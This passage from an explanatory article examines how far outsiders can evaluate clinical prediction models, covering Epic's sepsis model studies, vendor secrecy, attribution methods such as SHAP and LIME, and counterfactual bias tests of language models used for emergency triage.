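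A better explanation for the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures is that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Karandeep Singh, who led the Michigan work, explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. It also dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh's team used a definition based on clinical signs, close to those used by Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). He said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

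Later research fits this explanation. A 2023 study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes found an AUROC of 0.83 for the same model, at the top of Epic's range. A developer and an outside evaluator can therefore both calculate the AUROC correctly and still differ by 0.2. The higher figure does not vindicate the model, because hospitals buy a warning score to find sick patients, not to predict how their stays will be coded for billing.

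### Was the score following the doctors?

Epic's definition of onset also raised concern, because a model trained to predict when a doctor intervenes may rely on signs that she already suspects sepsis. In an invented regression, a patient has log-odds of −4 and an antibiotic order has a weight of 2. The predicted risk rises from 1.8% to 11.9% when the doctor orders antibiotics. She then receives an alert about a patient she has already begun to treat, and the alert counts as a correct prediction.

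Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They took the scores from 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician already suspected sepsis.

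| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The last row matters most to a hospital because, in 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

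The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 may have occurred because the model relies on what clinicians do, or because it has less data earlier in the stay. The typical record held 22 laboratory and medication orders when clinicians first acted, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two causes, Kamran and colleagues built a simple regression from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The difficulty of predicting earlier might therefore account for about 0.09 of the drop, which leaves about 0.06 for reliance on clinicians. This split is rough because the two models use different inputs.

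Kamran and colleagues suspected that antibiotic orders, which were among the model's inputs, were the explanation. The AUROC was 0.55 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics or fluids, but it was lower, at 0.49, when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or lactate test. Antibiotics may therefore not be the whole explanation, although clinicians also tend to order tests earlier, when prediction is harder. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* that the team suspected some of the data encoded clinicians' own suspicions.

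With the equation, the team could have checked this directly by reading the weight for antibiotics, subtracting it from the score of every patient who had received them, and seeing how the ranking changed.

### The same weights in other hospitals

The original model has the same weights everywhere, but its accuracy varies widely. When four health systems tested it on recent patients, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals in one network, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very ill patients.

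*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, again with a threshold of 6. The model alerted on 4.9% of visits, a far smaller share than in Michigan, and caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

Accuracy can also change over time in the same place. When COVID-19 reached the United States, sepsis alerts rose sharply at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts*. The hospitals were using the same model on a different mix of patients.

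None of these tests required access to the weights. Together they showed that the model often failed, where it failed and for which kinds of patient. Another hospital could use the results to predict how the model would perform there only by rough comparison with hospitals that had similar patients.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the regression with boosted trees that use 66 inputs, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. It now defines sepsis by the Sepsis-3 clinical criteria, which require a suspected infection and failing organs, instead of by billing codes. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

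*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest evaluation so far. It covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had retrained the model locally.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
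| Alerts that were correct at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version was more accurate than the original at every site. Its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before clinicians' first orders were counted, a test the original had failed. But a score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan and not at the other three systems, so no hospital can safely copy another's threshold.

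Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has not yet had a blood count. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of the total.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts without showing clinicians the scores, so that they could not react to them. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition of sepsis that Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's definition. Depending on the definition, between 2,366 and 5,832 of the 198,494 encounters counted as sepsis.

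Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis, but the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test. The model may therefore still draw on some of the clinicians' suspicion.

Researchers can also get very different results from the same scores by evaluating them differently. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalisations. They first used one score per stay, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed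 within eight hours of each prediction. The AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, but 0.62 may be unusually low. Locally retrained versions had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 in similar analyses at other hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues also simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy for too many alerts. This lowered the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted warnings that patients needed later.

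Even careful analysis of the scores leaves two problems with the Sepsis-3 definition. It counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed therefore counts as not having sepsis, even though a warning score is meant to find such patients. Sepsis-3 may also date the onset too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Mass General Brigham, the model's typical warning came 3.4 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

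### Four levels of access

The questions experts can answer depend on what the vendor lets them see. Each level in the table includes the access in the rows above it.

| Access | Questions experts can answer | Questions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only, matched with patients' records | How many cases does the score miss, and how many alarms are false? At which hospitals and for which groups? Does it warn before clinicians act? | Why does it fail? How would it do at a hospital that has never run it? |
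| Freely chosen queries | Does the score rise if only the antibiotic order changes? What happens if a test result is missing? | Does it behave differently for combinations that nobody has tried? |
| Full equation or code | What does every weight or branch do? What score would patients at any other hospital have received? How does the ranking change if an expert edits a weight? | Why did the data produce this weight? Is the target a sensible one? |
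| Training data and target definition | Did billing habits or past treatment produce the weight? Does a model with a better target or fewer inputs do better? | Do patients do better when staff use the score? |

Nearly everything researchers have published about the original model comes from the first level. Those findings were enough to warn hospitals against the model but not to repair it, because an evaluator who knows only that the scores come too late cannot tell whether to remove the antibiotic input, change the target or start again.

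Evaluators would have learned more, with little effort, by querying the model. They could run a counterfactual test by entering two invented patients who differ only in whether antibiotics were ordered. In a plain logistic regression, the difference between the two patients' log-odds is the weight for antibiotics. If a vendor allows unlimited queries on a simple model, evaluators can therefore work out nearly all of its weights.

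With the equation, a hospital could calculate scores for its own past patients and see how well the model would perform there before buying it. The equation would not show that Epic had trained the model on billing codes. Evaluators learned this from information about how Epic had developed the model, and that information proved at least as useful as a list of weights would have been.

Access also depends on whether someone is an Epic customer. Epic told Jercich that its customers have "complete transparency" into the model, and Dutta and colleagues say that full details of how Epic developed the new version are available to customers. A statistician at a university without an Epic contract, or a patient's family, does not have this access. Kamran and colleagues report that the three organisations whose records trained the original model are anonymous even to customers.

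Hospitals that retrain a vendor's model on their own data now know more about it. Mass General Brigham trained its version of Epic's model on about 250,000 of its own encounters, so it holds the training data and knows what the model was trained to predict. But Epic still decided which inputs the model uses and how the program builds its trees. The hospital can therefore investigate a fault thoroughly but may still depend on Epic to fix it. Each hospital that retrains the model also has its own parameters, so there is no longer a single set to publish.

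### Why vendors keep parameters secret

The most obvious argument for keeping the parameters undisclosed is commercial. A regression is a short list of numbers, so a competitor could copy in an afternoon what a company spent years developing. If companies can't earn money from prediction models, fewer will build and maintain them, and hospitals may be left with older, cruder scores.

Ben Van Calster and colleagues rejected this argument in 2019, in *Predictive analytics in health care*. They say developers should make the algorithm behind any medical prediction publicly available, with working software if the model is too complex to print. Others could then test it independently, compare its accuracy between places and over time, and update it. They call hiding an algorithm for commercial gain unethical, because nobody outside the company can check whether it works or when it has changed.

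The history of Epic's model supports the case for testing more clearly than the case for full publication. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports the Michigan team's complaint that performance documents for proprietary models are confidential and that no independent expert has reviewed them. The Michigan study came three years after the model's release, when hundreds of hospitals had already adopted it. Publishing the equation in 2018 would have let any of them test it on old records before adopting it. Requiring Epic to publish independent test results, with a precise definition of sepsis, might also have let them assess it first.

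Companies would also lose more money from publishing the parameters of some products than others. Much of the value of Epic's model comes from its connection to the hospital's records, which a competitor could not copy from a list of weights. A company that sells only a formula has more to lose, but it could still give the parameters to independent evaluators who agree to keep them confidential. The public would then have to trust the evaluators.

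Vendors can also argue that publishing the weights encourages gaming. If a clinician knows that new confusion adds a lot to the score, she may exaggerate it to get her patient seen sooner. The danger is real when patients compete for a liver, but smaller for a sepsis warning, where an exaggerated entry mainly causes a false alarm, though enough false alarms would take nurses away from other patients. Secrecy offers limited protection in either case, since clinicians can guess that confusion or low blood pressure raises the score. Designers can reduce gaming more directly by preferring inputs that are hard to exaggerate, such as laboratory results, and by auditing the others.

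The remaining argument is that published versions go out of date. Someone may build an old formula into a website or a local program and keep using it after the developer has corrected it. A version number and an expiry date would reduce this risk but not remove it. Keeping the weights secret has not removed it either, since more than 100 organisations were still running Epic's original model nearly three years after Epic released a better one.

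Singh wants more regulatory oversight of clinical software, and more open-source models that hospitals can easily test and switch off if they prove useless. Disclosure laws seldom give outsiders access to the weights, so what experts can establish depends largely, for now, on what developers and researchers choose to publish.

### What published studies report

TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model in medicine. Gary Collins and colleagues published it in 2024 to update the 2015 TRIPOD statement. Researchers who use it should define the outcome and how far ahead the model predicts it, describe the patients and inputs, explain how they handled missing data, and report accuracy with margins of error, including for important groups of patients. For a new model, they should also provide enough detail, such as the formula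 or code, for others to make predictions with it, and state any restrictions on access.

The checklist governs reporting but cannot force a company to disclose anything. Both large 2026 evaluations of Epic's new version followed it, but a reader of either still could not calculate a patient's score.

Many papers fall well short of these standards. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2022) used the original TRIPOD checklist to assess 152 studies that had developed medical prediction models by machine learning. The typical study met about 39% of the items that applied to it, and only about 5% specified the model fully enough for someone else to use it. Parameters therefore often go unpublished even when no company is protecting a product. These studies appeared before TRIPOD+AI, so they do not show whether the new checklist has improved reporting.

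Ashour and colleagues found 27 comparative studies of triage published between 2010 and 2025. The models' AUROCs for hospital admission ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, and the studies differed too much to combine. Only two of the studies that reported accuracy concerned children. The review's findings on fairness between groups were projections from assumptions, not observed results.

The review found poor reporting of calibration and a lack of external validation, and these problems matter more when the weights are secret. If a published score is poorly calibrated, a hospital can at least recalculate it and adjust the intercept before using it on patients. With an undisclosed model, the hospital depends on tests reported by others, which often leave out calibration.

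### Why each update needs a new evaluation

A test result applies to one version of a model. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* that an update can improve overall accuracy and still make the ranking worse for some patients. They simulated an update on the records of 78,475 emergency visits. Three hours after a patient arrived, the old model used triage details and monitored vital signs to predict whether the hospital would admit them. The researchers then trained two replacements on the same larger set of records. One kept the old inputs, and the other added laboratory results, which were available within those three hours for 83% of visits.

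Each model listed the 20% of patients it ranked highest, as a department might do to decide whom to look at first.

| | Same inputs | With laboratory results |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| All admitted patients who were on the list | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Admitted patients with laboratory results | 37.5% | 41.6% |
| Admitted patients without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% |

In a typical test set, 889 patients had no laboratory results and later needed admission. The model with the old inputs put about 167 of them on the list, and the updated model about 38. A second hospital's records gave almost the same result: the share listed fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. A hospital that looked only at the first two rows would miss this drop and install the update.

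Siddappa and colleagues had the weights and the training data, so they could investigate the cause. They built one version that used only whether a patient had laboratory results, not the results themselves. It identified 9.6% of the untested patients who needed admission, about half as many as the model with the old inputs. Doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem less ill, and the updated model evidently ranked untested patients lower because of this pattern. The lower ranking is often correct, and the updated model's predicted risks for untested patients were closer to the true rates than before. But some patients are untested only because staff have not reached them yet, and a list of whom to see first should not rank them lower for that reason.

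The weights for the old inputs changed too. The weight for age fell from 0.55 to 0.41 per standard deviation, probably because older patients are tested more often and the laboratory results now carried part of the same information. An untested patient 1.5 standard deviations older than average would lose 0.21 from the log-odds, which could drop them behind a younger untested patient even though nobody had learned anything new about either.

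In exchange, the update added about three tested patients who needed admission for every untested patient who needed it and dropped off the list. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether doctors were already attending to the tested patients, which cannot be determined from the records. Admission is also an imperfect sign of urgency. When the researchers predicted intensive care or death instead, the share of untested patients on a list of the top 5% fell less, from 30.7% to 22.7%.

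Several attempts to repair the model itself recovered only part of the loss. The successful repair reserved for untested patients the share of the list they would have had without the laboratory results. The list then caught 18.7% of the untested patients who needed admission and 38.1% of all admitted patients, nearly as many as the update caught without the repair. It still caught slightly fewer of the untested Black patients who needed admission than the model with the old inputs did, 11.7% compared with 14.2%. A hospital could use the same repair on a proprietary model, because it requires only the scores and a record of who has been tested. But the hospital would first have to know that the vendor had changed the model, and think to check the untested patients separately.

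## How far can the weighting of a complex statistical model be reconstructed?

Epic's revised sepsis model consists of boosted trees. A hospital that had every branch of these trees could calculate any patient's score, but it could not look up how much weight the model gives to a low oxygen level, because the code contains no such number. Researchers have developed ways to estimate this weight from the model's behaviour, and developers of triage models increasingly publish such estimates.

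### Why there is no weight for each symptom

In boosted trees, the amount that low oxygen adds to the log-odds depends on the patient's other inputs. For example, a tree might first check whether oxygen saturation is below 92%. If it is, the tree checks age and adds 0.3 to the log-odds for a patient under 65 or 1.1 for an older patient. The next tree might check oxygen only in patients with a fast pulse. In a model with 300 trees, oxygen can affect the score in dozens of places.

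In a neural network, the effect of one input can depend on another. Suppose one unit adds low oxygen and fast breathing (each 1 if present and 0 if absent), subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 0 for a patient with one of the signs and 1 for a patient with both. The weight connecting low oxygen to this unit is 1, but its effect on the estimated risk depends on whether the patient is breathing fast and on how the next layer uses the output.

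### Dividing one prediction among the inputs

An attribution is the calculated share of one prediction assigned to an input. The best-known attribution method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced it, based on a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together.

In an invented model, the risk is 2% for a patient with neither low oxygen nor fast breathing, 8% with low oxygen alone, 6% with fast breathing alone and 20% with both. Having both signs therefore raises the risk by 18 percentage points. The share of this increase attributed to low oxygen depends on which sign one adds first.

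| Order | Points from low oxygen | Points from fast breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen first | 8 − 2 = 6 | 20 − 8 = 12 |
| Fast breathing first | 20 − 6 = 14 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **10** | **8** |

The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order. In symbols:

share of input i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

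Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, this fraction is always 1/2, so low oxygen gets (6 + 14)/2 = 10 points and fast breathing gets (4 + 12)/2 = 8.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of dividing a prediction that meets three conditions. The shares and the starting value must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The calculation grows quickly with the number of inputs, and 23 inputs have more than 8 million combinations. Software therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample, but it can calculate them exactly for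 tree models. *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* (Brown, Marostica and Martini, 2026) does so for a model of hospital admission.

The shares also depend on the scale. In log-odds, low oxygen adds 1.45 for a patient with normal breathing and 1.37 for one with fast breathing, so its weight is nearly fixed. A plain regression with weights of 1.45 and 1.14 would give a patient with both signs a risk of 21%, almost the same as the invented model. Low oxygen adds 14 percentage points with fast breathing and 6 with normal breathing mainly because the patient with fast breathing starts at a higher risk, where the same increase in log-odds adds more percentage points. An expert who saw only percentage points might conclude that the two signs reinforce each other in the model, when they hardly do.

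LIME, a slightly older method described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), fits a simple model around one patient. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's record, runs them through the complex model, and fits a small regression to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the real patient. The weights of this regression are the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The regression only has to match the model near this patient, so its weights may be wrong for another. It can fail even for this patient if the model's output changes abruptly between similar records, though the software can measure and report how well the regression fits.

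### From one patient to the whole model

SHAP and LIME each explain one prediction at a time. To summarise a whole model, researchers often calculate SHAP values for many patients and average their absolute values.

This average can hide an input that has a large effect on the predictions for a few patients. If a past organ transplant adds 1.0 to the log-odds but only 2% of patients have had one, its average is about 0.04, so it would rank near the bottom of most lists. The asthma pattern in the Pittsburgh models could be missed in the same way if few patients had asthma.

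Other methods summarise the model as a whole rather than explain single predictions. To measure permutation importance, researchers shuffle one input's values among the patients and see how much worse the model performs. For a partial dependence plot, they set one input to a series of values for every patient and draw the average prediction at each value.

### Three triage studies from 2026

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the urgency level that staff at a Korean university hospital had assigned. They summarised their chosen model with permutation importance and partial dependence plots rather than SHAP. In *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to explain individual predictions and whole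 models at three Mayo Clinic emergency departments in the United States. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used SHAP to summarise a model from a hospital in Luzhou, China.

| | Korea | Mayo Clinic | Luzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 133,198 visits | 620,729 visits for training, 183,789 for testing | 1,842 patients |
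| Target | triage level assigned by staff | hospital admission | intensive care, resuscitation, death or similar within 72 hours |
| Model explained | random forest | boosted trees | boosted trees |
| Performance | same level as staff in 61.0% of visits | AUROC 0.870 | AUROC 0.831 |
| Alternative | boosted trees, 67.4% | logistic regression, 0.802 | logistic regression, 0.821 |
| Ranked highest | pain, age, systolic blood pressure | nurse's triage level | oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, triage level |

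The Korean model was within one level of the staff's decision in 91.6% of visits. Assigning every patient to level 3 would have done almost as well, at 89.4%, because just over half of the patients were at level 3 and most of the others were at level 2 or 4.

Song and colleagues chose the random forest over the more accurate boosted trees because they considered it easier for clinicians to understand. But nobody can read a whole random forest either, and both of their explanation methods would have worked on the boosted trees too. The Luzhou hospital's logistic regression was a better alternative, since it was almost as accurate as the boosted trees and doctors could have read its weights directly.

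None of the three studies reports asking clinicians to judge the explanations. The researchers relied largely on their own view that the rankings made clinical sense, and Brown and colleagues say they did not test whether the explanations increase trust or improve decisions. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular professionals mostly supported SHAP, though one admitted not knowing what a SHAP value is.

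The Korean result for pain shows why this is a weak test. Song and colleagues say pain's first place fits clinical intuition, and their plot shows the chance of a level 1 or 2 rising sharply with the pain score. In their data, however, the median pain score was 0 at both levels and 4 at level 3. More pain may still raise the urgency of otherwise similar patients. But patients in cardiac arrest cannot report pain, so a score of 0 could belong to someone who is comfortable or unconscious. Permutation importance measures how much the model relies on the pain score without distinguishing between these cases.

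### Models that copy the nurse

Pain ranked first in Korea but only seventh in Luzhou, where patients who became critically ill and those who did not both had an average pain score of 3.6 out of 10. The two hospitals have different patients, but the choice of target probably explains much of the difference in ranking. Pain affects the level a nurse assigns, but it may be a poor guide to who will need intensive care. *Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (Solaiman, Sebastian and Tobden, 2026) used death in hospital as the target for 10,000 American emergency patients and found that measures of breathing and oxygen were the most influential.

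A model trained on nurses' triage levels learns to reproduce their judgement, including their mistakes. If nurses routinely assign level 3 to newly confused older patients who need level 2, the model will do the same, and a SHAP chart will correctly show that confusion has little influence on its output. The chart will not indicate that confusion should count for more, and a nurse with the same habit will probably find it reassuring.

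Song and colleagues acknowledge that their model learned to repeat any errors in the staff's assessments, and recommend that future studies use outcomes such as death or intensive care. Their undertriage rate of 21.7% has the same limitation, because it counts cases in which the model chose a less urgent level than the staff did, and the staff may have been wrong in some of them.

The nurse's judgement still has some influence on a model with a better target. The Mayo Clinic model predicts admission, but its most influential input is the level that the nurse has just assigned. Brown and colleagues add that the recorded type of complaint and manner of arrival may also reflect the nurse's judgement. If the nurse underestimates a patient, the model's input contains the same mistake.

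Wu and colleagues rebuilt their model without the nurse's triage level, which had ranked third among the inputs, to test how much the model depended on it. The AUROC fell only from 0.828 to 0.817, because the other inputs contained most of the same information. A high rank therefore means that the model uses an input, but the model might perform nearly as well without it.

### The choice of baseline

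Every SHAP value is relative to a baseline. In the invented example, the baseline is the prediction for a patient with neither sign. In practice, it is usually the average prediction for a background group of patients, and changing this group can turn a positive share into a negative one.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear model with independent inputs, where an input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Suppose age has a weight of 0.03 per year and the patient is 60. Compared with a department where the average age is 45, age adds 0.45 to the log-odds. For the same patient and model, it subtracts 0.60 compared with a geriatric ward where the average is 80.

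*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports an even stronger effect with another method, integrated gradients, where two common baselines can give opposite signs for most inputs. It argues that this is a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present one answer as the only correct one, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. This is reasonable, but a nurse who sees "age: lowers risk" is unlikely to ask who the patient is being compared with.

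### Inputs that rise and fall together

SHAP also needs values for the inputs it treats as unknown. One approach draws them from the background group without considering the patient's known values, and another uses only values consistent with the known ones. The two approaches can produce very different explanations when inputs are correlated.

The two blood markers described earlier always rise and fall together. An average patient has a value of 1 for both, and the patient whose result is being explained has a value of 2 for both.

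| Weights in the model | Shares if filled in independently | Shares if filled in to fit known values |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| −0.5 and 1.5 | −0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The independent approach recovers the model's actual weights. The other approach gives the same answer for two very different models, and gives half the credit to a marker that the first model ignores. *RelShap* (2026) describes this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

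An expert checking whether a model directly uses ethnicity would want the first approach, because the second could give ethnicity a share even if its weight were zero. But the first could mislead if the model disadvantaged a group through inputs that stand in for ethnicity, such as address, because it would still give ethnicity no share.

Filling in values independently also creates patients who could not exist. The Korean model's inputs include systolic pressure, diastolic pressure and heart rate, as well as two figures calculated from them. When the researchers shuffled systolic pressure alone, the calculated figures no longer matched it. Those figures still gave the model some information about blood pressure, so the measured importance of systolic pressure is probably too low.

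*RelShap* partly solves this problem by ruling out impossible combinations, such as an age of 35 with a life stage of "older". But more realistic explanations may be harder to follow. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version of SHAP that treats every missing input as independent, which creates more impossible combinations.

### Explanations that disagree or deceive

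Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on eight models and four datasets and found frequent disagreement. Of the practitioners interviewed for the study, 84% had encountered the problem in their own work, and they had no principled way to decide which explanation to believe. According to *MCIR* (2026), the methods measure different things, so their rankings of the inputs need not match. It proposes measuring what each input adds beyond the inputs most closely related to it.

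A single method can also give different answers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces differences between SHAP explanations to random sampling, the choice of background data and model training. At one Mayo Clinic site, two boosted-tree models had AUROCs of 0.891 and 0.885 on the same patients, but SHAP ranked breathing rate first in one and the nurse's triage level first in the other. Both rankings may be right because they describe different models, but neither shows which input matters most for patients in general.

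Someone can also make an explanation misleading on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed on criminal-justice and credit data that someone can build a model that discriminates by race or sex but has innocent-looking LIME and SHAP explanations. The paper did not test medical models and is not evidence that any triage vendor has done this, but it does mean that a hospital should not accept a vendor's SHAP charts as proof that a model is fair. The hospital can compare the model's errors across groups of its own patients, which does not require trusting an explanation. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

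### What evaluators can use attribution for

Attribution helps find inputs that a model should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. The researchers also cite a medical case in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the outcome. An explanation that listed this number would immediately expose a problem that an accuracy test on similar records would miss.

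At the bedside, attribution can help staff find a wrong entry. Brown and colleagues give the example of a 79-year-old with shortness of breath and an oxygen saturation of 89%, whose predicted chance of admission was 85%. SHAP listed low oxygen among the main reasons for the prediction. If the sensor had slipped off the patient's finger, a nurse who saw that list would know which measurement to repeat.

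An expert cannot use a SHAP value to predict how the risk would change with a new reading. Suppose two models use only breathing rate, and both give a patient breathing 20 times a minute a risk of 2%. The average risk in both is 5%, so breathing rate has the same SHAP value in each, −3 percentage points. But in the first model the risk jumps to 12% at 21 breaths a minute, while in the second it stays at 2% until the rate reaches 30 and then jumps to 32%.

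A counterfactual test would distinguish these models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing on some questions about how the model behaves. The paper recommends defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. An evaluator who wants to know whether confusion moves patients up the queue should therefore change the confusion entry in many real records and count how often the order changes.

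Attribution also does not explain why a pattern exists. If SHAP had been available in the 1990s, it might have shown the Pittsburgh team that asthma lowered the risk predicted by its neural networks, but not that intensive care was the likely reason. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that attributions are ambiguous without knowledge of causes, and proposes an attribution method that includes this knowledge.

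An expert also cannot tell from an attribution whether the prediction is right. The Mayo Clinic model systematically overestimated the chance of admission until the researchers recalibrated it. Their correction would lower the 79-year-old's predicted chance from 85% to roughly 77%. The SHAP values add up to the original prediction despite this error. The researchers could find the error only by comparing the model's predictions with the number of patients the hospitals had admitted.

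## What can be explained when a language model does the triage?

Qwen2.5-7B is a language model with about 7 billion weights, which anyone can download. Reading them at one per second would take more than 200 years and still wouldn't show a doctor how much new confusion in a patient affects the model's triage decision.

The language model reads the triage note as text and has no separate input for confusion. Its software splits the note into words and fragments of words, converts each into a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these lists through dozens of layers. Each layer mixes the lists, so the numbers for "confused" come to depend on whether "newly" or "not" is nearby. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one as the triage level. The same weights are also used to write poems and answer legal questions. One nurse might write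 "new confusion" and another "didn't recognise her daughter", and no single weight represents confusion in both notes.

Experts can read some decision parameters of such a system. The instructions given to the model (the prompt), the model's version, the permitted answers and the randomness setting usually fit on a page. To learn more, experts can change a detail of the note and see whether the answer changes, read the reasons the model writes, or measure the numbers inside the model as it runs.

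### Changing one detail of the record

Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center ran a counterfactual test on records from two American emergency departments, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. They formed pairs of patients who had looked equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three open-source models which patient should go first. Each model chose the patient who deteriorated well over half the time. The researchers then added one detail to that patient's record and asked again.

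*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail about patients. Describing the patient as a heavy user of the emergency department turned every model away from some of the patients who later got worse, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. These are the highest figures for any model and hospital. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance had no consistent harmful effect.

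Most counterfactual tests show only that an answer changed. Here the researchers knew which patient had deteriorated, so they could tell when a change made the answer worse. A worse answer still doesn't prove that the model is prejudiced. If frequent visitors deteriorate less often as a group, a model that learned this from accurate records would also rank them lower, and it would be wrong about the particular patients in this test.

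The researchers therefore also compared neutral and stigmatising wording, and the stigmatising version did more damage in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But some of the wordings also describe what a doctor would treat as different medical facts. One example in UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) compares a patient on maintenance treatment for opioid addiction with one who injected heroin that day.

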